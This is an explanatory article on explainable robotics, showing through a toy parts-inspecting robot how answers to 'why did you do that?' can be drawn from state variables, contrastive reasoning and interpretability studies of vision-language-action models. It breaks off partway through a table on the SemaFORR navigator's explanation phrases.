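# Explaining why a robot acted: natural-language answers drawn from state variables

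## Robot policies, state variables and a worked case

Explainable robotics is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how a robot can give people reasons for what it does. It is part of explainable AI, which deals with any program whose decisions people find hard to follow. Robots add a difficulty because they take one action after another in the same room as people, most of whom did not build them and will never look at their software. When one of them asks "why did you do that?", one way to answer is to name the facts about the situation that led to the action, such as that the part was out of reach or the feed was off.

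These explanations rely on two concepts, the robot's state and its policy. A state describes the situation at one moment using state variables, which are measured or computed quantities available to the robot's software, such as the position of the arm, the charge of the battery or the presence of an object in the camera image. An action is anything the robot can do at that moment, including doing nothing. The policy is the rule that gives the robot's action for each state.

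### A robot that inspects parts

Hayes and Shah (2017), who wrote a program that puts robot policies into words, tried it on a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. A cut-down version of that robot needs only three state variables, all of them yes-or-no:

- F, "stock feed on": true while the machine that delivers parts to the belt is running.
- D, "part detected": true when the camera software recognises a part on the belt.
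- R, "part reachable": true when a distance sensor registers an object within the arm's range.

The robot has two actions, inspect and wait. It inspects when all three variables are true and waits otherwise. Three yes-or-no variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each state has a three-digit label in the order FDR, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, 110 means "feed on, part detected, part not reachable".

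| State (FDR) | Situation as the software has it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Feed on, part detected, within reach | Inspect |
| 110 | Feed on, part detected, out of reach | Wait |
| 101 | Feed on, object within reach, no part recognised | Wait |
| 100 | Feed on, no part recognised, nothing within reach | Wait |
| 011 | Feed off, part detected, within reach | Wait |
| 010 | Feed off, part detected, out of reach | Wait |
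| 001 | Feed off, object within reach, no part recognised | Wait |
| 000 | Feed off, no part recognised, nothing within reach | Wait |

Seven of the eight states lead to the same action, so an onlooker can learn very little from a motionless arm. Suppose a worker at the belt sees the feed running and a part in plain view, and asks why the arm isn't moving. States 110, 101 and 100 all fit what the worker sees. In 110, the part is too far away, and pushing it closer will help. In 101, the camera has missed the part, and pushing it will do nothing. In 100, both problems are present. If the robot's log shows 110, an answer can be built from that entry and the matching row of the table.

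The worker may also ask about an inspection that did happen. For example, the arm starts inspecting a part that the worker checked by hand a minute earlier, and the log shows 111. No variable records whether a part has already been checked, so the policy cannot treat checked and unchecked parts differently.

The part that the camera misses shows the difference between the robot's internal state and the state of the world, which matters for every explanation of this kind. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent (a system that acts) keeps an internal state, passes it to the policy to get an action, and updates it after each new observation. The outside world has its own state, which the observations may reveal only partly. Textbooks often assume for simplicity that the two states are the same. They differ in state 101, where there is a part on the belt but none in the software's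 description, which is what the policy acts on.

### The same robot as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe a robot like this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists uses of the model outside robotics, including queueing, inventory control and recommender systems. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) defines the model with five elements.

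- S is the set of states, here the eight triples.
- A is the set of actions, here inspect and wait.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the robot takes action a in state s. If the robot waits in 110, the belt may carry the part into range, and the next state is then 111. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on what happened earlier, which is what "Markov" means.
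- r is the reward function. r(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

(Many texts write P for the transition function and R for the reward function. The small r here avoids a clash with R for "part reachable".)

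In this notation, a policy is a function π: S → A. For the belt robot, π(111) = inspect and π(110) = wait. Its policy is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same action. Some other policies give a probability for each action instead.

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the designer awards 10 points for a completed inspection, −2 for a failed attempt and 0 for waiting. Suppose also that the arm succeeds nine times in ten in state 111, and that any attempt in the other seven states counts as failed. The expected reward for inspecting in state 111 is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8.

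A robot's actions also affect what comes later, so the theory adds up rewards over time. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s and each action aₜ = π(sₜ).

The action value Q(s, a) is the same total, except that the robot first takes action a, whether or not π would choose it, and then follows π. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines both quantities and defines an optimal policy as one that gives the highest value in every state.

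The belt robot passes that test in the simplest setting, γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts. Q for waiting is 0 in every state. Q for inspecting is 8.8 in state 111 and −2 in each of the other seven states. Choosing the action with the larger Q in each state reproduces the table above.

### Where policies come from

An engineer can write a policy by hand. The belt robot needs only one line of code: if F, D and R are all true, inspect; otherwise, wait. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) class such agents as reactive in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*. A reactive agent responds to events one action at a time and has no model of the world, whereas a deliberative agent uses one to predict the consequences of its actions and plan ahead.

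A program can also learn a policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the program keeps a table of estimated Q values, one for each pair of state and action, and the robot takes the action with the higher value. The belt robot would need sixteen values. With the rewards above and enough practice in every state, they would settle near 8.8 and 0 for state 111 and near −2 and 0 for each of the other states, and the robot would behave exactly as it does with the engineer's line of code.

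Tables soon become too large, because every added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Twenty variables give 1,048,576 states, and a camera image has far too many possible values to list. A neural network replaces the table with a formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The belt robot needs only a single artificial neuron, which computes 2F + 2D + 2R − 5 and has the robot inspect if the result is above zero. The result is 1 when all three variables are true and at most −1 otherwise, so the robot behaves as it did with the table. Networks for harder tasks can have millions or billions of weights. At the upper end are vision-language-action models, which *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) describes as mapping camera images and language instructions to robot actions.

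None of these versions is much use to the worker at the belt. In a working controller, the readable line of code depends on a lot of other code. One routine compares a confidence score from the camera software with a threshold to set D, and another converts a distance reading to set R. To learn why the arm stayed still, someone would have to trace all of it using the sensor values from that moment. The learned table lists −2 for inspecting in state 110, but not what is wrong with inspecting there. A patient person can work out what the network's 2, 2, 2 and −5 amount to, but not what a million weights do, and few if any of those weights will correspond to a phrase like "out of reach". Engineers therefore sometimes train a readable imitation of the network, such as a decision tree.

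Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, go further and doubt that transparency about a learned policy helps much. In their view, it ultimately reveals which action the system has learned to take in which state, and the only reason the agent can add is that the action should maximise its cumulative reward. This is a fair criticism of the reasons the agent can give, but the link from state to action is more useful to the worker than the criticism suggests, because it shows whether a part is too far away or the camera has missed it.

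### Why people ask

People ask for reasons mostly when a robot does something they didn't expect. In an example from Sakai and Nagai, someone asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They gave 33 people from academic institutions short written scenes about a kitchen robot, each with an action that was likely to look odd, and asked them to rate their surprise from 1 to 5 and say whether they wanted an explanation.

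Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so this does not mean that 3.3 times as many people wanted one. If the ratings went into the regression unchanged, the fitted probability of wanting an explanation rises from about 42% at a rating of 1 to about 89% at a rating of 3. The sample is small, and participants saw only a still picture and written descriptions, not a robot in motion, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

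*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) describes an experiment very close to state 110. In it, 372 people watched videos of a robot that failed to pick up a cup and hand it over. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the viewers did not know this. The six versions differed in how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and in whether it shook its head. Viewers thought the robot should explain itself in all six, even when its movements revealed the most about the cause. When the robot did nothing at all, they also wanted to know about its earlier behaviour.

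In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan and colleagues (2019) found that people also want to know why a robot acted when its behaviour is unexpected but not a failure. In those cases they want to understand how the situation looks from the robot's perspective, whereas after a failure they want to repair or reprogram the robot.

Why-questions are a small part of what people would ask a robot. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 participants videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and participants rated their importance at 3.58 out of 5 on average, the second lowest of twelve categories. Questions about potential problems, many of them of the form "what happens if...?", were rated highest, at 4.01.

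The materials probably account for some of this. Most scenes showed robots carrying out their tasks and only a few showed failures, so little happened that would surprise people into asking "why". The result also matters less for explanations drawn from the state than it may seem to, because a policy covers states that have not come up yet. The robot can answer "What would you do if the feed stopped now?" from the table rows that begin with 0, but it cannot answer "What if you drop the part?" because no variable represents a dropped part.

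European law will also require some machines to explain their planned actions. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery takes effect in January 2027, according to FEES's *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. According to the text reprinted by Certifico, such a machine must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". A belt robot that runs on one fixed line of code would hardly count as self-evolving, but one that keeps learning at work might. Because the wording concerns planned actions, it does not clearly apply to questions that a worker asks afterwards.

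Whatever prompts the question, the answer should help people in three ways, which Wachowiak and colleagues and Sado and colleagues describe in similar terms. First, it should help the worker predict what the robot will do. A worker who learns that the part was out of reach can expect the arm to stay still when the next part stops in the same place. Second, it should help people find faults. If the answer is "no part detected" while a part lies in full view, they can check the camera. Third, it should help them decide how far to rely on the robot. A worker who knows that parts at the far edge of the belt go by uninspected can check those by hand.

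## What an answer to "why did you do that?" contains

The belt robot inspects a part at 10:42, when its log shows state 111, and a worker asks why it did so. A full answer would be, "At 10:42 I inspected the part instead of waiting because the feed was on, I had detected a part and it was within reach. I inspect whenever all three are true. I do this to catch faulty parts."

| Part of the answer | Here | Source |
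|---|---|---|
| Action and time | Inspect, 10:42 | Log |
| Alternative action | Wait | The question, or a guess at what the worker expected |
| Cited variables with their values | F = 1, D = 1, R = 1 | Log |
| General rule | Inspect when F, D and R are all true | Policy |
| Goal (optional) | Catch faulty parts | The designer's intention |

In practice, answers leave some parts for the listener to fill in, and the riskiest part to leave out is the rule. A worker who hears only "because the part is reachable" may conclude that the robot inspects anything it can reach. But the robot inspects only when all three conditions hold. R is true in four of the eight states, and the robot inspects in just one of them, so the worker's prediction would fail in the other three. "Because the part is out of reach" is a much safer explanation of waiting, because one missing condition is enough to make the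 robot wait, and it does so in all four states where R is false.

Sometimes the listener can supply the rule. For example, everyone knows that an arm can't inspect what it can't reach. The rule behind "Because the feed is off" is harder to guess. In state 011 a recognised part is within reach, and it isn't obvious to the worker why a stopped feed would make the arm ignore it, so the robot has to add "I inspect only while the feed is running". A rough test for whether the robot needs to state the rule is whether a newcomer to the plant could guess it from the cited fact.

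A rule without the values also fails, because it doesn't show which conditions held at 10:42. A statistic is even less useful. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of social science research, gives the example of a student who asks why she scored 50% in an exam. Her teacher won't satisfy her by replying that most students scored about 50%. The reply "I wait in seven states out of eight" wouldn't satisfy the worker either.

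### Four questions about one policy

People put several questions to a robot that sound alike but need different material.

| Question | What the robot needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you inspect that part?" | Log entry (111) and rule | "The feed was on, I had detected the part and it was within reach." |
| "Why didn't you inspect that part?" | Log entry (110) and rule | "It was out of reach." |
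| "When do you inspect?" | Rule | "Whenever the feed is on, I detect a part and it is within reach." |
| "What will you do if the feed stops?" | Rule and the imagined state | "I will wait." |

An answer to "why didn't you?" lists what was missing. A program can find this by comparing the logged state with states in which the robot does inspect. In state 110, only R was missing. In state 100, the answer has to cite both D and R, because the robot would still wait if only one of them changed.

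The answer to a "what will you do if" question may need a condition. "What will you do if a part comes within reach?" settles R but leaves F and D open, so "I will inspect it" would be too strong. The robot should say "I will inspect it if the feed is on and I detect it".

In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera sort a robot's questions by the reasoning they require, using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. They put "Why did I do this instead of that?" and "What if the state were different?" at imagining, the most demanding level. This overstates the difficulty for a robot with a known policy, because the program only has to read another row of the table. The questions are harder when changing one variable would also change another. Suppose the log shows 110 and the worker asks "What would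 you have done if I had pushed the part closer?" The row for 111 gives "inspect". But if the push would also have moved the part out of the camera's view, the state would have been 101, and the robot would have waited.

Anyone who asks a "why" question also assumes that something is true. Miller, following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, treats "Why did they do that?" as the yes-or-no question "Did they do that?" with "why" in front. The robot should therefore check the log to confirm that it did what the worker is asking about before it cites any variables. If the worker asks why the robot skipped a part that it did inspect, the robot should say that it inspected the part.

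### How the alternative action changes the answer

According to Miller, most researchers in this area hold that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, even when they mention only one. He calls the event that happened the "fact" and the event the questioner expected the "foil". For a robot, the foil is the alternative action. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told, "Because she was hot." This is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed. It is a poor one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well.

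The belt robot has only two actions, so the alternative to one is always the other. Suppose an engineer adds a third action, "look lower", which tilts the camera down. The robot takes this action in state 101, where something is within reach but the camera has recognised no part. The other seven rows stay the same, and the log again shows 111.

- "Why did you inspect rather than wait?" Changing F alone gives 011, and changing R alone gives 110. The robot waits in both. Changing D alone gives 101, where it looks lower. The answer is "because the feed was on and the part was within reach".
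- "Why did you inspect rather than look lower?" The robot looks lower only in 101, which differs from 111 in D. The answer is "because I had already detected the part".

The two answers share no variables, although the action, the moment and the policy are the same. If the robot cited the feed when asked about looking lower, it would repeat the mistake about Elizabeth, because the feed is on in both states.

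According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose account Miller adopts, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. This usually makes a contrastive question easier to answer than a bare "why P?" *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, likewise describes an answer as complete once it gives the difference between the two cases, even if nobody knows all the causes.

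Some questions compare two things that both happened. Miller, following Van Bouwel and Weber, separates contrasts between objects from contrasts between times. "Why did you inspect this part and not the one before?" compares two objects. If the log shows 111 for this part and 110 for the one before, the answer is reach. "Why are you waiting now, when you were inspecting a minute ago?" compares two times. If the log shows 011 now and 111 a minute ago, the answer is the feed. These contrasts are the easiest for a robot to explain because it can compare two recorded states without guessing what the worker had in mind.

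Workers often ask "Why did you do that?" without stating the alternative. Reading the question as "rather than anything else" is a poor default because the robot would have to give every cause. With three actions, it would have to cite F, D and R each time. Miller suggests asking the person, inferring the alternative from gaze or gesture, or assuming that the person expected what normally happens. The last suggestion suits the belt robot because surprise prompts so many of these questions. If the robot normally looks lower at that point in the shift, it can reasonably take "rather than look lower" as a first guess and include that guess in its answer: "I didn't look lower because I had already detected the part." The worker can then correct the guess if it is wrong.

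Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some questions have no hidden alternative, and that people ask these plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. A visitor on a factory tour who asks why the arm is moving may expect nothing in particular, and the full rule would probably help them more than a single variable.

### Which of the true causes to mention

Several variables may remain after the contrast has removed others. Miller finds that people rarely want them all and instead pick one or two, favouring the unusual. The Challenger space shuttle's explosion in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. Similarly, "the feed was on" is worth mentioning in a plant where the feed stops every few minutes, but not on a belt that runs all day.

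The answer should also depend on what the listener already knows. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about either George or the fight. They chose causes they thought the listener had not yet heard. A worker who can see that the feed is running doesn't need the robot to report it, but may need to know that the camera missed the part.

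Extra facts that seem harmless can weaken the effect of the relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his study time, which was either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when they told participants that the details were randomly selected. The participants had evidently assumed that anyone who mentions a detail has a reason to. Listeners may make the same assumption when a robot recites its battery charge and belt speed along with "out of reach".

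Short answers can limit how well people understand a system. Miller also reports an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied a music recommender's explanations of its choices. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though the benefit was smaller relative to the effort required. The worker who wants to get a part inspected needs only one variable, but the technician who will maintain the robot for years has reason to want the whole rule.

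### Goals, and what people expect from a robot

"Why" can also be a request for a purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates "how come?" from "what for?", and Sakai and Nagai apply the distinction to their robot that goes to the pantry for a cold drink. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?" by explaining why the refrigerator is no use, while "So that you can have a cold carbonated drink when heading out later on" gives the purpose of the trip. They consider answers to "what for?" particularly important.

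Experiments on how people explain human actions suggest when each kind of answer fits. When Leddo and colleagues asked why "Fred went to the restaurant", participants rated "Fred was hungry", a goal, above "Fred had money in his pocket", a precondition. McClure and Hilton found that preconditions matter more when something blocks the action, as when Fred wants a coffee and can't afford it. If this carries over to robots, state variables will satisfy people most when they ask why the robot did *not* act, and answers to "why did you inspect?" will more often need to include a goal as well.

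Whether it carries over depends on whether people see robots as acting for reasons. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose model Miller sets out at length, distinguishes four kinds of explanation. Applied to the belt robot, they look like this:

- **Reasons** are the beliefs and desires in the light of which someone acts: "The part was within reach, and I check every part I can."
- **Causal history** lies behind the reasons: "The engineer limited my range to 80 centimetres."
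- **Enabling factors** explain how an intended action succeeded: "My new gripper can turn small parts over."
- **Mere causes** explain behaviour that nobody intended: "A joint jammed."

The variables cited in an answer are reasons, or at least take the form of reasons, because they are the facts on which the policy acted. Citing them cannot replace an explanation in terms of mere causes. If the log shows 111 and "inspect" but the arm does not move, the policy chose correctly and something else went wrong, such as a jammed joint, which no row of the table can explain.

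De Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people give artificial agents human-like traits and will therefore expect robots to explain themselves in the same terms as people do. Some evidence supports this. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, found that people judged the behaviour of a person and a humanoid robot in largely similar ways. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) examined self-driving cars, which look nothing like people. In one survey, 54 participants explained what the cars did in 14 traffic scenarios. In another, 356 participants rated such explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness. They rated explanations that cite a purpose, such as "to reach the exit in time", significantly higher in quality than counterfactual ones, such as "it would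 have stayed in its lane if the van hadn't braked".

That is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain robots from state variables alone, and a good argument for adding a short statement of the robot's goal when it has one. But the participants were rating explanations, and a person can like an explanation without getting any better at predicting what the robot will do.

### Does talk of beliefs and goals mislead?

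Casas Roma, in *The Good, the Bad and the Robot*, objects to reports that a vacuuming robot "attacked" someone. If a hammer fell on a pedestrian, nobody would write that it had attacked them, because everyone sees that a hammer has no intention or awareness. Readers tend to overlook that a robot has none either. On this view, a belt robot that talks about what it wants encourages a false picture of what it is.

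Such talk can also produce false predictions. Datteri (2026) points out that attributing beliefs and desires to a robotic vacuum cleaner also assumes that it will act rationally on them. A person who wants something and meets an obstacle tries another way. In an example that Miller takes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, Romeo would climb over or knock down a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet would simply stop at the wall. A worker who hears "I want to inspect that part" may expect the robot to find another way, and so leave it to pull the part closer. In state 110, however, the belt robot waits.

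The usual reply comes from Dennett's view that beliefs and desires are tools for predicting behaviour. Two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will make the same predictions, even if one of them thinks those states are real and the other doesn't. Miller adds that everyday psychology may not describe what causes human behaviour either, but people use it because it works.

This reply answers Casas Roma better than it answers the worker, because "I want to inspect" leads to wrong predictions about the belt robot. A sensible test for each phrase is whether it leads to correct predictions. "I detected no part" passes, and in state 101 it is also more accurate than "there was no part". Malle and colleagues found that people use similar wording, as in "She thinks the key is in the house", which leaves room for the key to be somewhere else. "I want", "I tried" and "I decided" imply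 abilities that a fixed rule doesn't provide, and the belt robot can explain itself without them. "The purpose of inspecting is to catch faulty parts" gives the goal without claiming that the robot will pursue it by other means. "My goal is" is better justified for a robot that plans and stores its goals explicitly in its software, since an engineer can look up the goal and see what the robot does when its first plan fails.

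### Motor command, step or task

When the robot turns its elbow joint by twelve degrees, it may also be inspecting a part and working through the day's batch. Each of these actions has its own alternatives and state variables. The joint command depends on the current joint angles and the position of the part, the step "inspect" depends on F, D and R, and the task might depend on a production schedule.

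The verb in the question usually shows which level the question is about. "Why did you swing out so wide?" is about the movement, so "the feed was on" would be a useless reply. The policy in the table chooses only between inspecting and waiting, so its variables can explain only that choice. An explanation of the swing has to use the variables of the program that steers the arm.

Engineers can build the levels into the software. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich describe a method by Han and colleagues for robots that run on behaviour trees, which are branching structures that control when each action runs. The method divides the tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions, and generates explanations from that division. Sakai and Nagai warn that a robot explaining all its actions would give users far more than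 they could take in. They would adjust the detail to how much the user knows and trusts the robot. For the belt robot, the step is the natural default, because "inspect" and "wait" are the words a worker would use.

A worker can also ask about the rule itself, as in "Why do you ignore parts whenever the feed is off?" Cao and colleagues write such questions as "Why π?" and "Why not π′?", where π is the robot's policy and π′ is a different one. Quoting the log wouldn't answer the worker's question, because the worker already knows which state the robot was in and what it does in that state. The answer has to show that inspecting with the feed off would turn out worse. Under the rewards assumed earlier, a failed attempt scores −2 points and waiting scores 0.

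## Explaining from the state or from the robot's internal workings

An answer drawn from state variables leaves out how the robot's software arrives at its action. An internal account explains this in terms of code, stored values, weights or activations. The belt robot shows the difference because three very different programs can run it.

| Program | What it does in state 110 | Answer to "Why didn't you inspect?" |
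|---|---|---|
| If-statement | The tests for F and D succeed, the test for R fails, and the program selects "wait" | "The part was out of reach." |
| Lookup table of Q values | The program finds row 110, compares −2 for inspecting with 0 for waiting, and takes the larger | "The part was out of reach." |
| Single neuron | 2 + 2 + 0 − 5 = −1, which is not above zero, so the output is "wait" | "The part was out of reach." |

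The answer is the same for all three programs because they follow the same policy, so each would have inspected if R had been 1. An engineer could replace one program with another and the answer would still be true.

A technician looking for a fault needs the internal account. Suppose the robot starts trying to inspect parts in state 110. The technician can find the wrong action and its state in the log, but the repair depends on the program. In the if-statement, someone may have deleted the test for R. In the table, the value for inspecting in row 110 may have risen above 0. In the neuron, the −5 may have become −3, which gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

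Internal accounts can also help predict what a robot will do in states that nobody has tested. Suppose an engineer replaces the yes-or-no variable D with the camera software's confidence score, and the score is 0.6 while the feed is on and something is within reach. The neuron computes 2 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 − 5 = 0.2, so the robot inspects. An if-statement that requires a score of 0.8 makes it wait, and the table has no row for 0.6. Tests on the original eight states would have shown no difference between the programs, but the engineer can calculate from the neuron's weights that the robot will inspect at any score above 0.5.

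How to explain a larger network's actions depends largely on whether the network has learned a general rule or memorised examples. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* with an arm that grasps cups. The arm ran on a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step to produce a sequence of actions. They trained it on 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. Then they put the cup between those places, added distracting objects and fed in pictures of a cat and a dog. Each time, the output almost exactly matched one of the training sequences, whereas a policy that had learned to reach for the cup would have produced movements in between.

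They conclude from the network's behaviour, not its weights, that it works much like a lookup table. This suggests that if someone takes the cup away, the arm will probably still go through one of its practised grasps, which we could not predict from the explanation "the cup was on the left".

### How researchers get an internal account of a network

Suppose the belt robot's network works directly from the camera image. Researchers would usually take four steps to find out how it handles reach.

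1. Run the robot and record the network's activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Also record facts such as the distance to the part.
2. Search the recordings for an activation, or a combination of several, that tracks a concept. One number might stay near 1 while the part is out of reach and near 0 otherwise.
3. Check the match on recordings that played no part in the search.
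4. Set that number to 1 while a part is within reach. If the arm now waits, the number affects the choice of action.

The last step is necessary because networks carry information that they barely use. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of five vision-language-action models. The classifiers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet in a set of simulated tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96% with a blank instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. In tasks where the scene didn't make the goal obvious, success fell from 98% to 12%. "I picked up the soup because you asked me to" would therefore be a good explanation only in the second set of tasks.

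Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, took all four steps with OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, on simulated tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate. Single activations rarely have a meaning that anyone can name, because each one mixes parts of many quantities. To separate them, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of learned patterns called features:

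x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here uᵢ is the pattern for feature i, αᵢ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the total of the αs, which leaves most αs at zero. For OpenVLA, each list of 4,096 activations became a list of 16,384 features, with only 40 to 50 active at a time.

The researchers named features after concepts from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next". A concept had to be true at least 90% of the times its feature fired, and the name had to pass this test again on new starting positions and on an unfamiliar task. The researchers then held one feature at a time at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated arm ran. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. For those 12, neither other features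 nor a random pattern of equal size raised that share by more than 8 percentage points.

In the same test on another model, π0.5, strengthening the feature for movement in one direction cut such movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature predicted the movement correctly, but strengthening it pushed the arm the opposite way, which nobody would have discovered by stopping at step 3.

An account like this could distinguish failures that look the same from outside. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the network may have estimated the bowl's position wrongly or started closing the gripper too early. If the feature for closing is on while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is off, the researchers' program reports an early closure.

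So far, these diagnoses are unreliable. The reported type of failure matched the simulator's record in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple mechanical rule matched it in 16. Ahmed and colleagues blame their list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that separate one type of failure from another. Their rule for naming features may also contribute, because a feature could be named after a concept even if it fired in only 5% of the moments when the concept was true. When a feature doesn't fire, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network has missed something.

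Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found nameable parts of a model without training a second network. They worked out which words in the model's vocabulary each neuron makes more likely, grouped neurons whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "up" or "low", and forced a group to activate. In simulation, the "fast" neurons moved OpenVLA's arm 27.73% further on average than the "slow" ones. On a physical arm, "low" and "slow" had the intended effect, but "high" and "fast" changed little. The speed result is also indirect, because the researchers compared the movements the model predicted while the arm carried out its normal ones.

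Grant and colleagues tested whether the network π0.5 steers a robot arm towards an object or towards the place where the object used to be. They recorded the network's activations while a physical arm did one task, then wrote them over the activations during another. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. It never switched without the overwriting. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres before overwriting the activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the activations encode positions in the workspace, which would explain why small shifts in a scene make such models fail.

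That conclusion is too strong for the robot's normal operation. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component that generates the movements, and replaying activations so close to the output is similar to replaying the movements. Without the transplant, the arm did go to the object's new position.

### When the logged state does not explain the action

Sometimes the log shows 111 and the arm waits even though no joint has jammed, and F, D and R cannot explain why.

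The controller may store information that the log leaves out. For example, it may use a counter that isn't among the three variables to make the arm rest for two steps after a failed attempt. Once engineers add the counter to the state and log it, "I am resting after a failed attempt" is an ordinary explanation from state variables. Robots that compute their actions in batches have a similar problem. LingBot-VLA, another model that Ahmed and colleagues tested, computes fifty actions at once, and the robot carries out ten of them. The tenth action therefore depends on a camera image from nine steps earlier, so an explanation that cites the latest image may be wrong.

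Chance is another possible cause. A policy that inspects in state 111 with probability 0.9 will wait there about one time in ten, and no state variable differs between the times it waits and the times it inspects. The robot's honest answer is "I usually inspect in this situation, but I choose partly at random". An engineer who logs the random numbers can reproduce the decision, but the worker would learn nothing from them.

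The network may also respond to something nobody logged. If it works from the raw camera image, glare on the belt could stop the arm while F, D and R are all 1.

Engineers can often find the cause by clearing the controller's memory and rerunning the decision several times on the same raw sensor data. If the action varies, the decision is partly random. If the robot now inspects every time, its memory probably made it wait. If it still waits every time, the decision depends on something in the sensor data that F, D and R don't capture. This test works only if the robot stores its raw sensor data as well as the three variables.

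### A navigator built from reasons

Some controllers are much easier to explain because their internal steps are already reasons that people recognise. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that explains the decisions of SemaFORR, a controller that navigates a robot around a building without a map. SemaFORR consists of small procedures called Advisors, each representing one reason for moving. Greedy favours getting close to the target, ElbowRoom favours keeping away from obstacles, Convey favours well-used routes and Explorer favours unfamiliar places.

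A few Advisors apply strict rules first. Victory sends the robot towards a target with a clear path, AvoidWalls vetoes moves that end too close to an obstacle, and NotOpposite vetoes turning back to the previous orientation. If several actions remain, the other Advisors score each one from 0 to 10. The robot takes the action with the highest total and breaks ties at random. In this example from Korpan and colleagues, action 4 is a 1.6-metre move forward.

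| Advisor | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Support for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The last column measures how much an Advisor prefers an action to the other options:

support = (score for the action − the Advisor's mean score) / standard deviation of the Advisor's scores

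Greedy's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so its support for action 4 is (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49. ElbowRoom also gives action 4 a score of 10, but its scores for actions 2 and 3 are almost as high, so its support for action 4 is only 0.71. The program then turns each support value into a phrase.

| Support | Phrase |
|---|---|
| −1.5 or less | "really don't want" |
| Above −1.5, up to −0.75 | "don't want" |
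| Above −0.75, up to 0 | "somewhat don't want" |
| Above 0, up to 0.75 | "somewhat want" |
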